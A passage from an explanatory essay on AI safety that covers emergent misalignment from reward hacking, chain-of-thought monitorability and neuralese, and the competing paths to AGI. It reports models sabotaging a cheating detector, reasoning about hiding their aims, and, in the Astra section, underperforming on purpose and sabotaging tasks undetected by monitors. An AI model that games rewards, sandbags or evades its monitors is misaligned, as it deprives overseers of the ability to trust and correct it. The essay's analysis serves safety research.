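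### Cheating that spreads, and a remedy

Few companies would deliberately train a model to sabotage customers, but many have accidentally rewarded one for cheating. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They further trained a pretrained model on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks. Then they used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks they had chosen from Anthropic's production training, which they knew were open to cheating.

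The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it started doing worse on every test of misalignment they used, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. When they asked it to work on code for a tool that would detect this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of runs. When they simply asked what its goals were, in about half of its answers it reasoned about hiding its real aims.

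Ordinary human feedback training made the model behave well in conversations similar to those in the training, but it often remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A company that tested the model only in chat would have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers found that it helped to prevent the cheating, to make the safety training more varied, or to tell the model in its instructions during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With that instruction, the model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. Anthropic said it had started using this method, called *inoculation prompting*, in training Claude.

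The likely explanation is that when the instructions permit cheating, it is no longer something only a dishonest character would do, so training on it doesn't bring out such a character. The same explanation fits Betley's security class. Similarly, bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar elsewhere, because the rules allow it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately made cheating more likely, so their results don't show how often it happens in normal training. The results do show that reinforcement learning on realistic tasks can damage what a model learned from human text, and that a developer who knows about the damage can undo most of it with little effort. LeCun would have reason to welcome the second result. But the remedy works because the model still associates cheating with bad character, as a human writer would, and nobody knows whether that association would survive much more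 reinforcement learning.

### Reasoning in words

Imitation has also given developers a way to check on their models. *Readable reasoning*, or chain of thought, consists of the intermediate steps a model writes in ordinary language before it answers. People or a second AI acting as a monitor can read these steps.

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each word or piece of a word. Its depth is the number of steps it can do one after another before writing something down. If a problem takes 1,000 such steps and the model's depth is 100, the model has to write down an intermediate result, read it back in and continue at least nine times before the final answer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down one's working during a hard mathematics problem.

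Developers introduced these notes to make models more capable, and Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, calls their readability an "accidental safety benefit". Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* the night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague there that this kind of training would scale. They found the prospect of machines smarter than themselves sobering, but their research had given them a way to make models reason better.

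Being able to read a model's reasoning is a large benefit. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that monitoring a model's reasoning for misconduct can be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn (2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*) that reading the models' reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

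*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways that monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail. The reasoning may leave out information the monitor needs, it may include the information in a form nobody can understand, or the monitor may misread a clear statement. The first is the most serious, because no improvement to the monitor can recover what the model never wrote. Google reported in a safety document that training can make written reasoning less informative about what a model is doing (quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

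### Reasoning in numbers

Words carry much less information than a model's internal state. If a model chooses each piece of text from a vocabulary of about 130,000, one piece carries at most 17 bits, because 2¹⁷ is about 130,000. The model's internal state might consist of 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 160,000 bits. Much of that isn't useful, but a model that could carry its internal state forward directly would lose far less at each step. Researchers call reasoning that works this way *neuralese*.

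In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta found that a small language model did better with neuralese on some tasks and worse on others. They fed the model's last internal state back in as the next input instead of a word. On a set of logic puzzles that required planning, it got 97% right, compared with about 78% for the same model reasoning in words. On school mathematics problems, it got 34% right, compared with 43% in words.

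A *looped transformer* is a smaller step in the same direction. It runs its internal state through some of the same layers more than once before it writes the next piece of text. This adds depth without adding parameters, so a smaller and cheaper model can do more, and it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. In the example above, doubling the depth to 200 would reduce the notes needed from nine to four, and a depth of 1,000 would reduce them to zero.

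IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* uses the term "monitorability tax" for whatever a developer gives up by keeping a model's reasoning readable. If models that don't reason in words perform as well and cost less, each company has a reason to switch to them, even though all of them might prefer that nobody did.

### What developers promised

In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called the opportunity to monitor models through their readable reasoning fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. Researchers from competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, wrote it with Bengio and several independent safety researchers. The paper recommended that developers measure how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, publish the results, and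 consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If a new architecture made monitoring harder, developers should weigh that against its advantages.

None of this forbade a less readable design. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was similarly mild in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It recommended standard tests and said that developers should, "all else equal", prefer not to train the reasoning to look nice, but that condition is rarely met when one design is cheaper.

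OpenAI went further by committing not to apply direct training pressure to the written reasoning of its most advanced reasoning models. Its researchers Korbak, Carroll and Baker described this ongoing commitment in March 2026. They also promised to report how well each new model could control what it wrote in its reasoning, as an early warning that it might learn to hide something. At the time, they thought this ability was unlikely to be a major risk.

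### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used a looped transformer for part of Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Hashim. Steven Adler wrote that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Others told Kahn they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because rivals could copy the technique and take it further.

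Pachocki, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, replied that OpenAI cared deeply about readable reasoning. He didn't deny that Astra used looping but said its depth was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its work on hard problems and isn't a neuralese model. He also said that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that the 2025 paper had asked developers to report changes like looping.

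OpenAI reported the result but not the details of the design. In Astra's model card, it described "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the model's reasoning, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to the OpenAI overview, Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks without the company's monitors noticing.

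These results are less alarming than they sound, because OpenAI had instructed the model to evade its monitors and saw no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. The company therefore thinks the danger may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring about complicated plots, but less so about harmful acts that take one easy decision.

Later research by OpenAI supports the critics' point that architecture matters, but also the part of Pachocki's reply that said avoiding loops would not be enough. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some changes of architecture both help models reason without writing anything down, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase their control over what they do write. The researchers admit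 that these two abilities are imperfect measures of how well monitoring works, but they conclude that monitoring will become harder as models improve.

Pretraining gives models the decent habits that Byrnes finds reassuring, but improving it also makes their reasoning less visible. Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing among, so lower is better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can consistently do more without written reasoning. A developer who relies on more pretraining instead of reinforcement learning therefore can't expect to keep both the decent habits and the visible reasoning.

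### How much of this was chosen

No developer is known to have chosen imitation or introduced readable reasoning for the sake of safety. In both cases researchers wanted more capable models and noticed the safety benefit later. Nesov was right about this part of the history. But developers who notice the benefit can then try to protect it, which is a real form of selection for safety, though weaker than the optimists need.

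Anthropic's use of inoculation prompting is an easy example because adding a line of instructions takes almost no effort. OpenAI has made larger sacrifices for readable reasoning. If Pachocki's account is right, it limited its use of looping. It also uses outside tools to monitor all of Astra's work for misaligned behaviour, which it says takes significant computing power.

OpenAI nevertheless released Astra, whose reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's and which was built at least partly with a technique whose main advantage is efficiency. Tests that show good behaviour become harder to trust as a model's reasoning becomes less informative. This weakens the argument OpenAI could make that the decision was reasonable because Astra was better aligned by OpenAI's own tests and a well-behaved model needs less monitoring. OpenAI also hasn't published a comparison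 with a more heavily looped model, so outsiders can't tell how much performance it gave up to keep the reasoning as easy to monitor as it still is.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four measures of how natural and faithful a model's chain of thought is and how much it helps a monitor. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them published all four.

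The evidence so far suggests that developers will spend some money to keep a safety property they got by accident, but will accept less of it in exchange for a better model. Astra is only one case, and the loss may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that explicit training can make reasoning more useful to monitors, including in models where it had degraded, but nobody has established how well the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. If such training works, developers would build readable reasoning on purpose and would have to keep paying for it. draganover reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already discussing how to move beyond readable reasoning.

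## What other lines of research are competing to reach AGI, and how safe are they?

Language models get at least some of their decency from human writing. Several well-funded groups want to build AGI by training on much less human writing, or none. If one of them succeeds first, evidence about language models will be of little use, and the selection claim will hold only if that group has found another way to make its system safe.

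### Learning from experience

David Silver led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that an AI that only imitates people probably can't go far beyond them, because what people have already written doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. They expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

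One early example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trying out proofs in a system that checks them.

Silver and Sutton think human ratings limit an agent, because raters judge a suggestion before anyone has tried it. A rater may mark down an exercise programme that looks odd but would work. Silver and Sutton would rather measure the results, such as the user's resting heart rate, and let the agent work to improve them over months or years.

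Sutton has also sketched an architecture for such an agent in *The Oak Architecture*. Every part of the 
system keeps learning, and the system builds its own abstractions in five steps. A robot might notice that open doors are useful, set itself the task of opening doors, learn how to do it, learn to predict where that leads, and use the prediction in longer plans. Each round gives it more abstract tasks. No programmer writes these tasks, so a developer who wanted to know what the robot was trying to do would have to study it.

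### "Improve my fitness"

An agent that maximised a single measurement would be hard to steer, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward that changes with the user's wishes. For example, when a user types "improve my fitness", a neural network turns the request into a formula that combines heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent learns to raise its score on this formula. Meanwhile, the user reports how satisfied they are, and a second learning process adjusts the formula to increase their reported satisfaction.

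As a small example, suppose the formula gives one point per hour of sleep and *w* points per thousand steps, where *w* starts at 1.

| What the agent does | Steps recorded | Hours of sleep | Score if *w* = 1 | Score if *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suggests a daily walk | 8,000 | 8 | 16 | 10.4 |
| Pesters the user to walk late at night | 16,000 | 5 | 21 | 9.8 |
| Attaches the step counter to a paint shaker | 100,000 | 8 | 108 | 38 |

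An agent that has found only the first two plans will pester the user. The exhausted user complains, the second process lowers *w* to 0.3, and the agent goes back to suggesting a walk. Silver and Sutton mean this sort of correction when they write that people can often fix a bad reward by trial and error.

The paint shaker example comes from Byrnes's reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The paint shaker scores 92 × *w* points more than the daily walk, so the agent prefers it whenever the weight *w* is above zero. If *w* is zero, the agent has no reason to care about exercise. Adjusting the weight can't solve the problem, because no value of *w* makes the agent prefer what the user wanted.

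Byrnes makes the same point about formulas with 100 measurements, and calls the set of them a "100-dimensional snake pit". He argues that every one would lead a sufficiently powerful agent to do something terrible, so a clever method of choosing one doesn't help. The agent might drug the user to lengthen their sleep, or force them to exercise and stop them from switching it off.

Silver and Sutton could answer that the user would notice the paint shaker and complain, and that their neural network can learn a much subtler rule than a weighted sum, such as ignoring steps that don't raise the user's heart rate. But the system also has to measure the user's satisfaction. Byrnes argues that a capable agent could improve the user's reports by pressuring the user, or by exploiting errors in how the system reads them. Silver suggested on a DeepMind podcast that an agent told to make paperclips would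 notice people's distress and change course before it made too many. On Byrnes's view, such an agent would have a reason to reduce the signs of distress by whatever means worked.

How serious it is for an agent to cheat depends on what the agent can do. A fitness app that only sends messages can't fake exercise by attaching a fitness tracker to a paint shaker. But Silver and Sutton want agents that use computers and scientific instruments on their own for long periods and discover strategies no person would think of. Some of those strategies will be ways to cheat.

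A developer could limit the danger by rewarding only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. An agent with that goal gains nothing from collecting money or power for later. DeepMind researchers have studied a similar technique called MONA, in which the agent doesn't plan for distant rewards and an overseer judges whether each step looks sensible for the long run. But the overseer has no reason to approve a strategy that nobody understands, and such strategies are a large part of what Silver and Sutton hope agents will learn from experience. Byrnes reluctantly agrees with them that AGI will probably need long-term goals.

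One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested, more hopefully, that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before they can build extremely capable agents. An AI fitness coach that fakes its results is useless, so its maker has a commercial reason to fix it. This is a good argument about cheating that customers can see, but it is much less reassuring about an agent that does its job well until it is strong enough to ignore its owners.

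Silver and Sutton acknowledge that autonomous agents with long-term goals give people fewer chances to step in, and that an AI that has moved away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They are confident that more efficient ways to think than in human language exist. If an agent found one, its developers could no longer monitor its reasoning by reading it. They also admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

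They weigh these risks against some benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes how people live. Learning from the physical world also takes time, since even an AI that designs a drug has to wait for the trials, and they think this may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both men now run companies that are trying to build such agents. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, in Europe's largest seed round to date. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that by September the company had hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. Three of them had worked with him on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II.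 The company will train on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through a deal with Google Cloud, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

Ineffable goes further than the 2025 paper in rejecting human data. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin explain why the venture firm Sequoia invested in the company and describe its plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." Their best evidence is that when Silver's team stopped training its Go program on human games and let it learn only by playing itself, its Elo rating rose from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. A player rated 1,300 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in 1,800.

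But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Silver and Sutton write that earlier agents of this kind never moved from simulations to open-ended problems in the real world, which is why the field turned to human data. An agent that starts without human data also lacks human habits, good or bad. Its builders could add people's feedback later, and Silver and Sutton count people as part of an agent's environment, but the agent would have to learn what people want from scratch.

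The slow pace of physical experience may not restrain Ineffable much either. Huang and Lin write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". If that world is a simulation, it can run much faster than real time. A simulation lets developers watch an agent before it can affect anyone, but the agent may behave differently outside the simulation.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 after leaving John Carmack's company Keen Technologies. Sutton is sceptical of simulations. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. They want to build a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own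 AI lab*, quotes Sutton's view that deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas.

Oak Lab is much smaller so far. Javed announced in November that Sequoia, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners had led an investment in it, but *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* (2026) reports the amount is undisclosed.

Continual learning can make an agent's test results out of date, a problem that language models mostly don't have. When the British institute tests a finished language model, customers later use a model with the same parameters. An agent that learns all the time will have changed by the following week. If it then misbehaves, its developer can restore an older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but the agent will lose everything it has learned since that version.

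Neither company's backers have said much about how it will handle such problems. Huang and Lin do not mention safety. The British government also invested in Ineffable, and it offers the companies it backs access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. Its investment arm, Sovereign AI (2026), mentions no safety conditions in its announcement. Readers would not expect to find a safety plan in an investor's announcement, so these omissions are only weak evidence that the companies don't have one. The 2025 paper is still the clearest account of how either founder would keep such an agent under control, and it covers the subject in about a page.

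The founders also differ in how much they worry. Silver has endorsed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and he said on the podcast that making his approach safe would take an enormous amount of research. Sutton asked in a talk why people already feel threatened by AIs that "don't even exist yet". He denies arguing for human extinction. Byrnes accepts this, but thinks Sutton wrongly assumes that the only options are to build superintelligence as fast as possible, even if people may die out, or to prevent it forever through a worldwide dictatorship. If Byrnes has read him correctly, it is doubtful that Oak Lab has the will to build only safe AGI, though that will is usually the optimists' safest premise.

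### World models with guardrails

LeCun thinks language models will never understand the physical world well enough. He proposed an alternative in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which is trying to build it. AMI Labs raised just over $1 billion in March 2026 and describes the systems it wants to build as controllable and safe.

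Suppose a kitchen robot has to bring a knife to someone at the table. A planner proposes a sequence of movements, and a world model predicts what the kitchen will be like after each one. The robot then scores the predicted outcome against its objectives. Before the robot moves, the planner adjusts the movements until it can't improve the score. The world model makes abstract predictions that leave out details such as reflections on the floor, since nobody could predict every pixel.

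Some of the objectives describe the task, and others are guardrails. If *T* measures how badly a plan does the task and *G* is the predicted danger to people nearby, the robot could choose the plan with the lowest *T* + *kG*, where *k* is very large. It would then take a slower route to avoid a child. LeCun considers this safer than the usual way of making language models behave. A language model learns from examples to refuse harmful requests, but its training may not cover a very unusual request. A planner with guardrails checks every plan before acting, whatever the request.

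That is an advantage because it gives developers a definite place to put a safety rule. But the rule still has to recognise danger in the world model's predictions, and the planner's search makes its mistakes more dangerous. Suppose the rule catches 99% of dangerous plans. If the planner considers 10,000 plans and 1,000 of them are dangerous, ten dangerous plans get through. If dangerous plans tend to be faster, one of those ten could easily be the fastest plan left, and the robot will choose it. A better planner considers more plans, so it finds more dangerous ones that the rule misses.

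In 2023, Byrnes criticised LeCun's paper, focusing on what LeCun calls the intrinsic cost, a fixed part of the system that serves as its innate drives. LeCun suggests some possible drives, such as curiosity and pleasure at seeing joy in nearby people, but he doesn't write them out as code or argue in detail that a machine with these drives would be controllable. Byrnes argued that such drives would more likely lead a capable machine to escape human control. For instance, a curious machine can learn more if nobody can switch it off, and one that enjoys seeing happy faces could force people to look happy.

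LeCun's design would stop the system from changing its intrinsic cost, which protects a good drive but also preserves a bad one until a person corrects it. Byrnes granted that LeCun's architecture could lead to a controllable AI if somebody worked out what the intrinsic cost should be, so he and LeCun disagree mainly about whether this work can wait until engineers are building the machine.

World models are not yet capable enough to make the argument urgent. In 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta, its researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of data from robots. The model could plan the movements of a robot arm in a laboratory that was not in its training data, and the arm picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80% of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the model is still far from doing most intellectual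 work.

### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes expects AGI to resemble the brain, in a sense he explains in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the first post of a series on the safety of such systems. A brain-like AGI would use the main algorithms behind human intelligence, whether researchers copied them from the brain or reinvented them. It would not need to simulate individual neurons, and it would acquire most of its knowledge after its programmers switched it on.

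Byrnes also expects developers to save themselves work by not copying any part of the brain they find isn't needed for competence. People born without a sense of smell can be highly intelligent, and people born without a cerebellum can hold down a job. The innate drives that make most people care about one another may well be unnecessary too, so he predicts that brain-like AGI will by default have "radically nonhuman motivations".

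Byrnes points out that nonhuman motives need not be dangerous, but the coffee robot in Russell's example disables a person without having any human urge to dominate. A machine that learned a great deal about people wouldn't necessarily be kinder. Byrnes observes that hunters and soldiers use their understanding of other minds against the animals or people they are about to kill.

The obvious remedy is to copy the social drives as well. Byrnes believes this is possible in principle, since some people are both capable and kind. He is trying to work out how the brain produces such motives, and says that neither he nor anyone else has an answer yet.

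Astera, where Dileep George now works, is the best-funded group on this path, and Byrnes also names the neuroscientists Randall O'Reilly and Jeff Hawkins among those trying to invent AGI. Byrnes thinks the main obstacle is not knowing the right algorithm, rather than a shortage of chips, so others might be able to join them cheaply. He notes that even if a machine needed 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost less per hour than his local minimum wage. A brain uses about 20 watts, so the machine would use 20 kilowatts, which costs about $3 an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If he is right, the selection claim has to cover small companies and perhaps individuals, as well as the few firms that can afford enormous data centres.

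In the last revision of his post, in July 2024, Byrnes put the chance of AGI that is brain-like in the relevant sense well above 50%. He accepted that if systems like the language models of the day were only about five years from AGI, there would be almost no point in preparing for any other kind, but he called that "an awfully big 'if'". That scenario looks considerably more likely after the progress of 2025 and 2026.

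### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio has proposed *Scientist AI*, a design whose main purpose is safety. It would explain and predict, but have no goals in the world and take no actions there. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an alternative to general-purpose agents that plan and pursue goals on their own, and argues that the leading companies are taking a serious risk by building such agents.

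It would have two parts. The first would propose theories that could explain the evidence and estimate how probable each one is. The second would answer questions by combining the theories' predictions, so its answers wouldn't depend on a single theory that may be wrong.

Take an agent that wants to delete a large file from a shared store, as in Gray Swan's test. Suppose a Scientist AI thinks it 90% likely that nobody needs the file, in which case deleting it does no harm, and 10% likely that another team is using it, in which case the chance of harm is 80%. The total chance of harm is

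0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%.

A system that relied only on the more likely theory would approve the deletion. A Scientist AI would report 8%, and if its operators had set a limit of 1%, it would block the agent. Bengio and colleagues propose that a Scientist AI serve as a guardrail, in addition to helping human scientists, because they expect others may build agents anyway.

The limit would need to be very strict for an agent that takes many actions. If each of 10,000 actions carries a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the total chance is about 1%. The agent's search also creates the same difficulty as LeCun's planner, since it may find harmful plans whose risk the guardrail underestimates. A Scientist AI has one advantage over the reward in "improve my fitness", because it gains nothing when a plan passes and so has no reason to help the agent get around it, provided that training really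 has produced a system without goals of its own.

That proviso is the hardest part to establish, because developers would train a Scientist AI with much the same tools as other neural networks, which can learn something other than what their developers intended. Somebody could also turn even a perfect one into an agent with a few lines of code, for example by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably make them rich and having a program carry out the answer. The design would protect the world from a system's unintended aims only as long as its owners did not turn it into an agent.

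Bengio founded a non-profit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors, less than 3% of what Ineffable raised in a single round. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that this research had made him much more optimistic about solving the technical problem. But the 2025 paper is a research plan. To test it properly, LawZero would have to build a large, capable system this way and check whether it predicts well and stays free of goals.

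### Tools and agents

The idea of getting AI's benefits without building agents is older than Scientist AI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised it in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He compared such AI to Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. Such a tool calculates which action would best achieve a goal and explains the result to a person, who decides what to do. Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected this possibility, and that it might make AGI much safer.

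The independent writer Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that tools would lose to agents, partly because people are slow. A trading firm whose program has to wait for a person to approve each trade will lose to a firm whose program trades by itself.

Branwen's other reason is that agents can also be better at thinking, since learning and reasoning involve choices about what to look at next. For example, a machine might have a dial with 1,023 settings and fail above an unknown one. A program that chooses each test after seeing the last result can start in the middle, discard half the remaining settings each time, and find the limit in ten tests. A program that has to learn from tests somebody else ran in random order needs about 680 on average. An AI that can choose its own data, experiments and computations has this kind of advantage over one that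 can't.

The market has largely developed as Branwen argued it would. The first language models were close to Karnofsky's tools, since they produced text for people to act on. Companies then trained models to use computers and complete long tasks, and customers now pay for agents that work for hours without supervision. The British institute's July incident began with such agents.

But a system that chooses its own experiments isn't necessarily dangerous. It can rank possible tests by how much they would reveal and leave a person to run them, which loses some speed but keeps most of the advantage in the example of the dial. Branwen's argument is also weaker against a tool that checks an agent. Such a guardrail has to predict harm well, and quickly enough that people are willing to wait for it, but it doesn't have to outperform the agent at trading or programming.

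### Whether there is "no hope for their safety"

In 2023, Nesov wrote that he saw no hope for the safety of the lines of research competing with language models. AMI Labs, Ineffable, Oak Lab and LawZero did not exist then, and their plans make "no hope" too strong. Scientist AI is an attempt to make safety part of the design from the start, and LeCun's guardrails would at least provide a place to put a good safety rule. Byrnes, who has criticised these lines in more detail than almost anyone, thinks a safe reward function probably exists for an agent that learns from experience.

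Nesov's claim holds in a weaker form. None of the groups trying to build autonomous agents by these routes has published a plan that gives strong reason to expect safety at the level of AGI. Silver and Sutton's scheme relies on corrections that a capable agent could prevent or manipulate. LeCun hasn't specified what the most important part of his architecture should contain, and Byrnes says he has not yet found the motives a brain-like AGI would need. LawZero has the clearest safety argument but far less money than the others, and its design would be most useful as a check on other developers' agents.

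None of these lines looks as close to AGI as language models do. Silver's programs are superhuman at particular games, and world models can move objects around a table, but GPT-6 Astra and its rivals already do a wide range of difficult intellectual work. A new algorithm could quickly put another line ahead, and investors are funding that possibility. Kahn lists half a dozen new laboratories besides Ineffable, including Safe Superintelligence and Recursive Superintelligence, so the selection claim has to cover more developers than it did in 2023.

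These lines of research also overlap more than Nesov's contrast suggests. In 2025 Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from human data alone was slowing. Language models have improved a great deal since then, partly through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is a limited form of the experience Silver and Sutton recommend. A company that began with world models or reinforcement learning could also add human text later and recover some of the benefits of imitation. The first AGI may well combine these methods, and its safety will then depend on how much it relies on each.

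## Does competition stop a developer from choosing the safer design?

The more groups are working towards AGI, the less any one group's preference matters. A careful developer may choose the safest design it knows, but another developer may finish first with a different one. The careful developer may also start at a disadvantage because of the *safety cost*, the performance, money or time it gives up by choosing the safer design. AI researchers also call this the alignment tax.

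Competition can defeat a careful developer through bad luck, through one rival's mistake, or by making it rational for every developer to cut corners. These problems need different remedies, and a simple model of each helps to distinguish them.

### Which line arrives first

Suppose that one safe and one unsafe line of research are both trying to build AGI. Neither affects the other, and each has a constant chance of succeeding in any given month, however long it has been running. If *r*ₛ and *r*ᵤ are the rates at which the safe and unsafe lines succeed, the chance that the safe line comes first is its share of the total:

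*r*ₛ / (*r*ₛ + *r*ᵤ).

If a safe line and an unsafe line progress at equal rates, the safe line has a 50% chance of finishing first. If safety measures slow it by a quarter, its chance falls to 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 43%. The number of rivals matters more than this slowdown. Against four unsafe lines at full speed, the slowed safe line has about a 16% chance. To have a 90% chance against a single rival, a safe line would have to be nine times as fast as that rival.

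Nobody in this model chooses a design, so it represents Nesov's objection fairly. Its weakest assumption is the constant rate, because a group that has been making progress for years is more likely to finish next month than one that began last week. If each line would take five years on average but the unsafe line starts two years later, the safe line's chance of finishing first rises from 50% to 66%, or to 58% if safety work also slows it down.

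If language models really are the safer approach, optimists can therefore take some comfort from their current lead, which protects people even though safety wasn't the reason for it. But the lead lasts only while developers working on other approaches can't copy what language model developers have learned, and they can already buy the same chips and hire the same engineers.

### The most optimistic judge

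Now suppose there are five developers, all careful, and each could build the same unsafe design. They examine it separately, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a safe one. The chance that at least one of them builds it is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem. In their model, *N* people can each carry out a project whose true value is *V*, and each estimates that value with a random error. If the project is harmful, *V* is negative, and somebody misjudges it when their error is large enough to make the estimate positive. If this happens to each person with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them acts is

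1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

When the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each person has about a 16% chance (*p*) of wrongly judging the action to be beneficial, and among four people the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the person with the most favourable estimate acts, and the most favourable of many estimates is usually too high. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 when many others could have but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

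Sharing evidence can reduce the 41% a great deal, but how much depends on whether the developers' mistakes are really separate.

| How the five developers decide | Chance that anyone builds the unsafe design |
|---|---:|
| Each relies on its own evidence | 41% |
| All rely on the same evidence and make the same mistakes | 10% |
| They have separate evidence and obey a majority vote | 0.9% |
| They combine their separate evidence and act on the average estimate | 0.2% |

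The last figure assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and are equally large for all five. Real AI developers read the same papers, hire one another's staff and sometimes send their models to the same outside testers. Their mistakes therefore overlap, which probably puts the risk below 41% but also makes a vote less useful. If all five rely on a test that a dangerous model can recognise, sharing their results won't help them.

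Developers can also allow for the unilateralist's curse without talking to one another. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far above zero an estimate of a project's value should be before anyone acts on it, assuming that projects are as likely to be bad as good. With four people, each should act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. A developer that applied this rule would turn down designs it believed to be slightly beneficial, which is a lot to ask of a company with investors.

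Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions often catch individuals' mistakes. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the problem. But Armstrong thinks this protection is weakest for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI falls into all three categories.

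The 10% chance of a mistake may also be too low. Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that the risks are so uncertain that developers can easily convince themselves they will find a good enough solution. If that raises each developer's chance of a mistake to 20%, the chance that somebody goes ahead is 67%. Bostrom and colleagues add that people who judge a project harmful may never acquire the means to carry it out. Researchers who think AGI is too dangerous tend to avoid or leave the companies that build it, so those left to decide are more optimistic than the field as a whole.

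### A race in which everyone understands the danger

Better judgement would solve the problem of the optimistic judge, but not the one that *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes, because nobody in that paper's model makes a mistake about safety.

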